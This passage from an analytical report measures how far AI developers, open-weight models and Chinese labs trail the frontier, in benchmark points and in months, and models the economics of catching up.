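This makes a fixed band in points stricter over time. A developer that always stayed one year behind the leader would have trailed by about 8 points before the change and 15 after it, so it would have dropped out of the ten-point group without slowing down. A developer that stayed eight points behind throughout would have nearly halved its delay, but a count in points would show no improvement.

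Whether to measure the gap in points or months depends on the reader's purpose. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. A gap in points therefore shows how much better the leader's model is, which matters to a customer choosing between two models. Someone planning around when others will have the same capability has more use for a gap in months, which shows how long the leader's advantage lasts.

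At the new pace, eight points and six months should be almost the same threshold. In practice they give very different counts.

| End of | Within 8 points | Within 6 months | Rise in the top score over the previous 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Dec 2024 | 2 | 6 | 12.7 |
| June 2025 | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Dec 2025 | 3 | 3 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Aug 2026 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

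The last column shows why. In June 2024, a developer had to be within 3.8 points of the leader to match the best score of six months earlier. In December, because of o1, it could be 12.7 points behind and still do so. So after a leap, the group looks too small if measured in points and too large if measured in months, and the reverse happens after a slow half-year.

A change that appears in both columns is more reliable. Both counts more than doubled between June and August 2026, so the followers did catch up that summer, but two months is too short to establish a trend.

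### How far each developer has trailed

Counts don't show how much a single developer's position moves. In the table below, a developer's lag is the time since another developer first beat its best score. The lag grows until the developer releases a better model, and is zero while the developer leads. The first column gives the smallest and largest lags from January 2025 to August 2026, calculated from Epoch AI's September scores.

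| Developer | Range of lags, in months | End of Feb 2026 | End of Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 0–7 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 0–8 | 3 | 6 |
| xAI | 3–10 | 3 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 3–10 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 1–12 | 10 | 7 |
| Meta | 5–19 | 18 | 7 |
| Mistral | 8–20 | 18 | 20 |

Most of these ranges overlap. DeepSeek was one month behind in January 2025, just after it released R1, and a little over twelve months behind in April 2026, just before it released V4. A headline reporting either gap at the time would have been accurate but misleading about where DeepSeek usually stands. Anthropic and Google have both led, and both have also spent time more than half a year behind.

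Small differences in score can change a developer's lag by months, because the record score rises in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.1 in April, so Anthropic was more than five months behind on the day of the release. If Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.6 points higher, it would have beaten every model released before August, and Anthropic's lag would have been less than two months.

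Meta's lag changed more than anyone else's. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind the leader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed Llama's score only one month before Llama's release, although Epoch AI's smoothed trend line had passed it about five months before the release. Llama 4 was 11.6 points behind when it came out in April 2025, and Meta released nothing better for a year. By the end of February 2026, the gap was 23 points, which is 18 months at Epoch AI's estimated pace of 15.5 points a year, or 20 months at its other estimate of 14 points a year.

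Muse Spark cut Meta's gap from 25.5 points to 6 in one day, April 8, 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 9 points two weeks later, and two updates had narrowed it to about 7 by the end of August.

Meta spent almost 16 months outside the ten-point group. A window from July 2024 to March 2026 shows the group losing a member, and one from January 2025 to August 2026 shows it gaining one. A window that covers Meta's whole absence, from before it left until after it returned, shows no change.

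A departure from the group can be temporary, and a count can't show in advance which ones will be. At the end of February 2026, Meta and Mistral were equally far behind. Six months later, Meta had rejoined the group and Mistral had fallen further behind.

### Windows that mislead less

The simplest remedy is to count at fixed intervals, chosen in advance. At the ends of the four quarters of 2024, the ten-point group had 5, 8, 6 and 4 members. In 2025 it had 4, 6, 8 and 6, and it had 5 at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2026. A fixed schedule prevents anyone from picking convenient dates, but the count can still depend on which day the quarter ends. The count for March 2026 would have been 8 instead of 5 if the quarter had ended on March 4, the day before GPT-5.4 Pro came out.

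Averaging removes more of this noise. The next table averages the month-end counts for January to August of each year, so all three columns cover the same months.

| Average number of developers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Within 10 points | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The ten-point group shows no trend. Its average size was 6.1 over the full year 2024 and 6.3 over the full year 2025, far from a doubling. Comparing these full-year averages is probably the fairest single way to judge whether the wider group grew over the period.

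The five-point group shrank by about one developer in 2026, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic pulled away from Google in the spring. It is too early to conclude much from this drop, because Google's recovery in the autumn may raise the average for the whole year, and the drop is partly a result of measuring in points while the frontier moves quickly.

Averages are slow to reflect changes in the group's size. If three new developers had permanently joined the group in July 2026, the average for January to August would have risen by less than one. Averages also don't show which companies are in the group. A group that always has six members could consist of the same six companies for years, or half of them could change every year.

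Counting only developers that stay in the group for two model generations deals with this turnover. Under one version of the rule, a developer counts if it is in the ten-point group now and its previous generation of models also came within ten points of the leader at some time. Seven of the eight developers in the group in August 2026 pass. Meta fails because Llama 4 never came within ten points. Moonshot qualifies with Kimi K2 and K3, and xAI with Grok 3 and Grok 4. DeepSeek qualifies with V3 and V4, though the first V4 model was 12.5 points behind and only later updates brought it within ten.

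In June 2024 the ten-point group also had eight members, but only two to four of them pass the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly pass. The results for Google and Mistral depend on whether Gemini 1.5 and Mistral's larger models count as new generations or as updates to old ones. For most of the others, the previous generation was too far behind or has no score.

The group was the same size on both dates, but more of its members in 2026 had produced two good generations of models. This is evidence of widening that a simple count misses. Part of the change is due to age, however, because several developers in the 2024 group were new to building large models and hadn't had time for two good generations. The two-generation rule is also slow to include newcomers. Moonshot would not have counted until July 2026, a year after K2 first put it within seven points of the leader.

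An even stricter test requires a developer to be in the group at every quarter-end from March 2024 to June 2026, and again in August. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meet it. Twelve developers were within ten points on at least one of those eleven dates, including Alibaba and DeepSeek on seven each and xAI on five.

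## Measuring how far open-weight and Chinese developers lag

Published estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was two, four, six or seven months behind, depending on who measured it and how.

The gap between open and closed models is close to the gap between China and the United States, and people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026.

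### How to measure a lag

The calculation needs a capability scale and a dated list of the closed models that set records on it. Let *F*(*t*) be the best closed score available on day *t*. If a follower with score *s* comes out on day *t*₀, its lag is

*t*₀ − (the first day on which *F*(*t*) ≥ *s*).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024.

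A model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but published the weights on July 27. That eleven-day gap is more than a tenth of the 95-day lag that Raschka reports for the model.

A follower's lag grows until its next release, so measuring it on release day makes followers look closer than a daily average does. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If Kimi K3 had been the best open-weight model for the whole 100 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, the lag would have risen from 95 days to 195, averaging about 145, and then dropped to 64.

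Analysts must also choose whether to date a gap by when it opened or when it closed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, assigns the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 to January 2025, when R1 closed the gap. This shows the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. Assigning the gap to September 2024, when o1-preview opened it, would show how long a new closed model keeps its advantage. That is often more useful to know, but nobody can measure it yet for the newest models, and an average that leaves out the gaps still open will make recent gaps look too short.

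### GLM-5.2 by two rules

GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and had an ECI score of 152.7 before the September refit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, was the first closed model to exceed that score, at 153.5. By the simple rule, GLM-5.2 was 210 days, or 6.9 months, behind.

Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule. It looks for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. To test significance, it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If the open-weight model beats a past leader in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

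The effect is roughly to add an allowance for measurement error to the follower's score. If the two models' 90% intervals extend *h*₁ and *h*₂ points on either side of their scores, and the errors are independent, the allowance is about

√(*h*₁² + *h*₂²).

This comes to nearly three points for intervals four or five points wide, like those in the September table. GLM-5.2 then counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led from December 2025. The first leader clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 is GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9 and was released on February 5, 2026. That makes the lag 131 days, or 4.3 months, instead of 6.9 months.

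Because the allowance is added to the follower's side, it can only shorten the lag. It also grows with uncertainty, so a model can appear closer to the front just because it has few test results. The result can also change abruptly. In the September scores, the leader at the end of December was 3.1 points above GLM-5.2, just outside the allowance, which would return the lag to about six months.

Other evaluators tested the same model. They include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing unit, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

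| How GLM-5.2 was measured | Closed model used for comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, first higher score | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| ECI, with an allowance for error | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 |
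| Z.ai's own claim for coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |

### The average gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI applied its rule to every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the old leader's, the average rose to six months.

Over the same period, the best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average (90% interval 7 to 11), or about six months of progress at the recent pace. That agrees with the strict rule, because neither measure includes an allowance. The "four months" and "8 points" in the same finding therefore describe slightly different gaps. Six months is the better figure for comparison with estimates that use raw scores.

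Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months from METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long as the open models' and was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizon is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models'. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. I would not put much weight on this projection, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

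Raschka's December figures are the most recent. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Comparing the 93 days with Epoch AI's six months makes Moonshot look better than it should, because K3.1 Pro had been out for only a month and the two indexes can give different lags for the same model. When Kimi K3's weights came out, it was 95 days behind on the Progress Index. On the ECI, the first record-holder above it was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so its lag was 144 days. If K3.1 Pro's results differ in the same way, its lag on the ECI would be between four and five months.

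### The gap between China and the United States

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This estimate covers both open and closed Chinese models, and it counts two models as equal if they score within one point of each other. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

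No Chinese model has ever held the top ECI score. At the end of 2025, none had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3. Based on the September scores, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it and 5.9 months behind at the end of August, so last summer's gap was shorter than the old average but within the old range.

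Many people drew a stronger conclusion from Kimi K3. American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Fable 5 had been out for five weeks when K3 was released. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

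Test results depend heavily on the subject. On a ranking of front-end coding, where developers vote on websites that models build, K3 scored 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, becoming the first Chinese model to take the lead. On the hardest section of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. Both results appear in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On expert office work, Mozilla gives Fable 5 a 92-point rating lead, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons.

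Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 therefore lost to Fable 5 on about two-thirds of the benchmarks, even though Moonshot had picked them. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. That fits the index scores much better than a lag of weeks.

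### Cyber capability

The lag in hacking skill matters most to defenders, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use after release. The lag is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can run a model on private machines that hacks as well as today's best closed models.

The lag seems to be somewhat longer for cyber capability than for general capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months on its Cyber ECI, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. This index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build a working attack from a known flaw, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains. The safety group Lyptus Research had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,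 safety researchers find*.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a little lower, and is down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. This is the best evidence that any lag has recently shrunk. But the estimate doesn't cover the largest recent advance, in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce those jumps.

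Kimi K3 trails the strongest models at cyberattack tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged step 11. Any open-weight model that still can't match GPT-5.5 in December is more than seven months behind in this field.

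### Tuning to public tests

Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks than closed-model developers do. If so, every lag measured on those benchmarks is shorter than the real lag.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as closed models that were two months old. On its own tests, which include non-public ones, CAISI (2026) found the model about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

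CAISI uses a simpler version of the ECI's statistical method, fitted to single tasks and without the slopes. It converts capability into a rating on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 14 times as high.

Part of the eight-month lag comes from CAISI's choice of tests rather than from tuning. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including cyber and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst. It solved 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but was within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics. A set of tests with more mathematics and fewer cyber tasks would give a shorter lag even without any tuning.

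Public and private tests are easier to compare within one field. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points (75% to 81%). On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it trailed by 36 points (42% to 78%). The gap may be wider partly because PortBench is harder, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% on it, and Z.ai presents GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Opus 4.7.

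*How far behind are open models?* extends the comparison to 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Based on about 110 such crossings, it estimates a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones.

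The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath problems, and testing closed models on the ARC reasoning puzzles has exposed some of the puzzles to the companies that serve those models. Either would raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models on its own rented machines and first checking that it could reproduce the developers' published scores. It still found that DeepSeek lagged by eight months. So the typical lag on unfamiliar tasks is probably longer than the four to six months that public tests suggest, though perhaps not twice as long.

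### Whether one scale can cover several years

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis object to measuring all models with one set of benchmarks. They argue that each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its time, and that people lose interest in it once developers have pushed scores close to 100%. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and compare models within each era on tests from that time. For early scaling, they compare Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests that include grade-school arithmetic problems and short programming exercises.

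They find that the gap moves in cycles. A closed lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. They also report that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the ECI, which links old and new benchmarks because, as Epoch AI notes, individual benchmarks typically become saturated within one to three years. In the ECI's formula, a benchmark on which two models both score near 100% has almost no effect on the difference between them, so that difference depends on the harder tests. In a simple average of percentages, the old tests would narrow the gap between strong models.

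But the ECI does put every ability on a single scale, and the objection is stronger there. If the newest closed models are mainly better at long, independent work, and most benchmarks in the index still test short questions, a follower that is good at short questions will seem closer to the frontier than it is. Kimi K3 ranks first in front-end coding but does poorly in hard mathematics, a difference that a single score doesn't show. Linking benchmarks solves the problem of saturated tests but can't capture skills that none of them measure.

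To check the claim of halving, the table lists each leading closed model with the first later open-weight model that matched its ECI score. The scores are Epoch AI's from May 2026, except Kimi K3's, which is from September.

| Closed model | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.0 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
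| o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 155.9 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 |

The wait more than halved between GPT-4 and o1, then stayed between six and nine months. Several rows would show a shorter wait if near misses counted. For example, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 0.6 points below o1, and matching it would have cut that wait to about five months. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 after 148 days (4.9 months), which suggests the wait may be getting shorter again.

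This doesn't refute SemiAnalysis, which measures only how long followers take to match the first closed model of an era. That model is often a rough version of a new idea, and followers can match it when the leader is already well past it. R1 matched o1-preview in 4.3 months, but by then OpenAI had released o1. Three eras also give only three catch-up times, and therefore two halvings, which is very little evidence for a trend.

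### The open-weight releases of 2026

Until October, nearly all of the year's strongest open-weight models were Chinese. That month, Meta announced Muse Spark Open, and the startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that these two models cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models by about half. Without them, Lambert reckons, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than any Western one.

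| Model | Developer | Weights released | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 27 | 157.3 on the ECI | 95 days at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | August 18 | Best open model on the Cyber ECI | 6–7 months in cyber |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Mid-October | Probably near 155 on the ECI | Roughly 8–10 months |
| Beam | Reflection (US) | Not yet by October 17 | Below Muse Spark Open | No estimate |
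| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Late October | 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | No estimate |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 4 | 337 on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 1 | 323 on the Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |

The scores come from four different scales, so only the lags can be compared, and only loosely. The figure for Muse Spark Open is inferred from Muse Spark 1.2. Lambert thinks the open model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training that lowered its Intelligence Index score by about one point. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 on the ECI, a level that closed models reached between December 2025 and February 2026.

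GLM-5.3 is difficult to place because it had no general ECI score in the September table. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and used the same base model as for GLM-5.2. Lambert places it with Kimi K3 and ahead of Muse Spark Open, so it was probably within six months of the leader when it came out.

Mistral Large 4 was much further back, scoring 38 on the Intelligence Index, more than 20 points behind second-placed GPT-6.2 Astra. Releasing open weights does not by itself show that a developer is near the frontier.

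In early December, two of the seven were within six months of the leader on Raschka's measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well within that limit. Ergo was within it by only days, because its six months are counted from the release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and end on December 9. Kimi K3 had already passed the limit, since it only matched a level that closed models reached in April. Under a three-month limit, none of the seven would have qualified on December 3, although K3.1 Pro would have qualified on December 1.

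### Whether the lag has shrunk since 2024

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average open-weight lag | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Raschka, lag at release | 71 days (Llama 3.1, 2024), 130 days (R1, 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Smallest in January 2025 | Larger by spring 2026 |
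| AISI, cyber tasks | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |

These estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking, and most of the changes are small. Epoch AI's average lag rose by a month, and its gap in points rose from about 7 in its October 2025 estimate to 8, with an interval that still includes 7. Raschka's lags are shortest in 2024 and late 2026 and longer in between. The analysis of 17 benchmarks ends before Kimi K3, so it doesn't cover the summer's catching up. Mozilla's gap of five ECI points dates from September 1, when that catching up was at its height.

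The lag most likely shrank a great deal between GPT-4's release and the middle of 2024, and has since fluctuated around a fairly steady level, about four to six months on public tests. Followers did well in the summer and autumn of 2026, but K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's 71 days more than two years earlier. Because the frontier sped up, followers have had to improve almost twice as fast as before just to keep the lag steady.

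## Why followers can catch up for less money

A follower that stays a few months behind the leader can spend less than the leader did. Each year a given capability takes fewer operations to train, and each operation costs less. Followers can also read published methods, build on released weights, hire experienced staff and train on the leader's outputs. But the leader benefits from cheaper training too, so falling costs don't necessarily narrow the gap.

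### The falling price of a given capability

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an older estimate that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, or about 41% growth a year. By either estimate, cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the saving.

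The larger part comes from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Better network designs, cleaner data and better training procedures all raise it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the improvement by assuming that capability *C* rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain from adding compute to an unchanged recipe, and *b* rises as the recipe improves. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

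Together with cheaper chips, that makes training 7.8 times cheaper each year (6 × 1.3). A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. With no gain, only cheaper chips lower the cost, so the capability that cost $100 million still costs $59 million after two years.

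Other estimation methods give lower rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed progress over the same period from experiments on individual innovations and could account for only a slower rate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024 in methods that developers share, or about 3.4-fold a year.

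| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Cost of a $100 million capability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | $13 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | $7.5 million |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4-fold | $5 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | $1.6 million |

Two actual price declines support the estimates in the middle of the table. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of nearly fourfold a year, including improvements in hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Both examples are old and progress may have sped up since, but 7.8-fold a year is at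 the optimistic end.

### Papers, weights and people

A leader pays for the experiments that fail as well as the one that works, while a follower that reads about the result pays only to repeat the success. Knowing that something worked helps a follower even if the leader doesn't explain how. OpenAI didn't publish the method behind its o1 reasoning model, but DeepSeek learned from o1's existence that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek then published its own method for R1, which saved later developers most of the work of finding one.

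The leaders now publish much less. In 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in detail, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Developers of open-weight models publish some of these details about their own models, though the leaders can read their papers too.

A developer can skip pretraining by further training a model whose weights someone else has released. This is the cheapest way to get a good model, but it is not a way to become a frontier developer. A developer that does its own pretraining can still use open-weight models to produce training examples, grade answers during reinforcement learning and check its own progress.

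Unpublished methods can still spread when people change jobs. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. An engineer who has worked on a large training run knows which promising ideas failed, and papers rarely report that. The value of this knowledge is hard to measure, but Meta's enormous pay offers in 2025 show that one follower valued it highly.

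### From a falling price to a lag

A short calculation turns these rates into a lag. Let a developer's effective compute be its training budget multiplied by the computing that a dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency. If the leader's budget grows 3.5 times a year, its effective compute grows each year by a factor of

*G* = 3.5 × 1.3 × 6 ≈ 27.

Suppose a follower always has a fraction *f* of the leader's budget, pays the same prices for chips and uses equally good algorithms. It then has the effective compute that the leader had *T* years ago, where *G*^(−*T*) = *f*. Solving for the lag gives

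*T* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *G*.

A follower with one tenth of the leader's budget is about 8 months behind. The lag grows with the logarithm of the budget ratio, so a follower with one hundredth of the budget is only about 17 months behind.

A follower whose budget grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind each year. If the follower's budget doubles annually while the leader's grows 3.5-fold, the follower's budget as a fraction of the leader's shrinks by a factor of 3.5/2 = 1.75 each year, and the lag grows by ln(1.75)/ln(27) ≈ 0.17 years, or about two months. At that rate, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 18 months behind after five years.

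This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that growth is steady, capability depends only on effective compute, both developers spend the same share of their money on training, and training takes no time. With the lowest algorithmic gain in the table, the lag at one tenth of the budget is 12 months instead of 8. If the leader keeps each improvement secret for six months, the follower's algorithms are about 2.4 times less efficient, which adds about three months to the lag.

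As with measured lags, a faster or slower pace changes the lag in months but not the gap in capability. If the leader's budget stopped growing, *G* would fall to 7.8 and the lag at one tenth would rise to 13 months, but the follower's model would be no worse relative to the leader's.

A tenfold increase in compute raises a model's ECI score by about nine points, if the index's two anchor models are used to convert the *Rosetta Stone* scale. Estimates from the three Llama families range from seven to eleven points. So a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be near the edge of the ten-point group, and one with a hundredth would be far outside it.

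The formula can also estimate a follower's effective compute from its lag. A lag of four to six months, typical of the best open-weight models on public tests, implies between a fifth and a third of the leader's effective compute. A developer that achieves this lag with a much smaller share of the leader's budget must have some other advantage.

### Leaders gain from efficiency too

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher capability on the same budget. Suppose one developer has $1 billion, another has $10 million, and training becomes ten times more efficient. The smaller developer can now train a model that would have cost $100 million before, but the larger one can train a model that would have cost $10 billion, so the ratio between them is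 still 100 to 1.

Greater efficiency is enough to bring developers over a fixed threshold, but it brings them closer to the leader only if the leader benefits less from it than they do. This explains how the number of developers past GPT-4's level could rise from one to fourteen while the number within ten points of the leader showed no trend.

Followers can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and anyone can match the best. A ceiling doesn't help followers much in direct contests such as financial trading or litigation, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide the outcome. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because they have built their work around its products.

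Returns can also diminish without any ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they diminish so strongly that even a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is now effective compute. The loss can never fall below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of whatever remains above that floor.

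They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 a year with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Under the assumed growth rates, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the second developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the first.

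The result depends on whether loss is the right measure. In the *Rosetta Stone* model, capability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, so the gap in this example would keep growing forever. Small differences in loss can also matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time.

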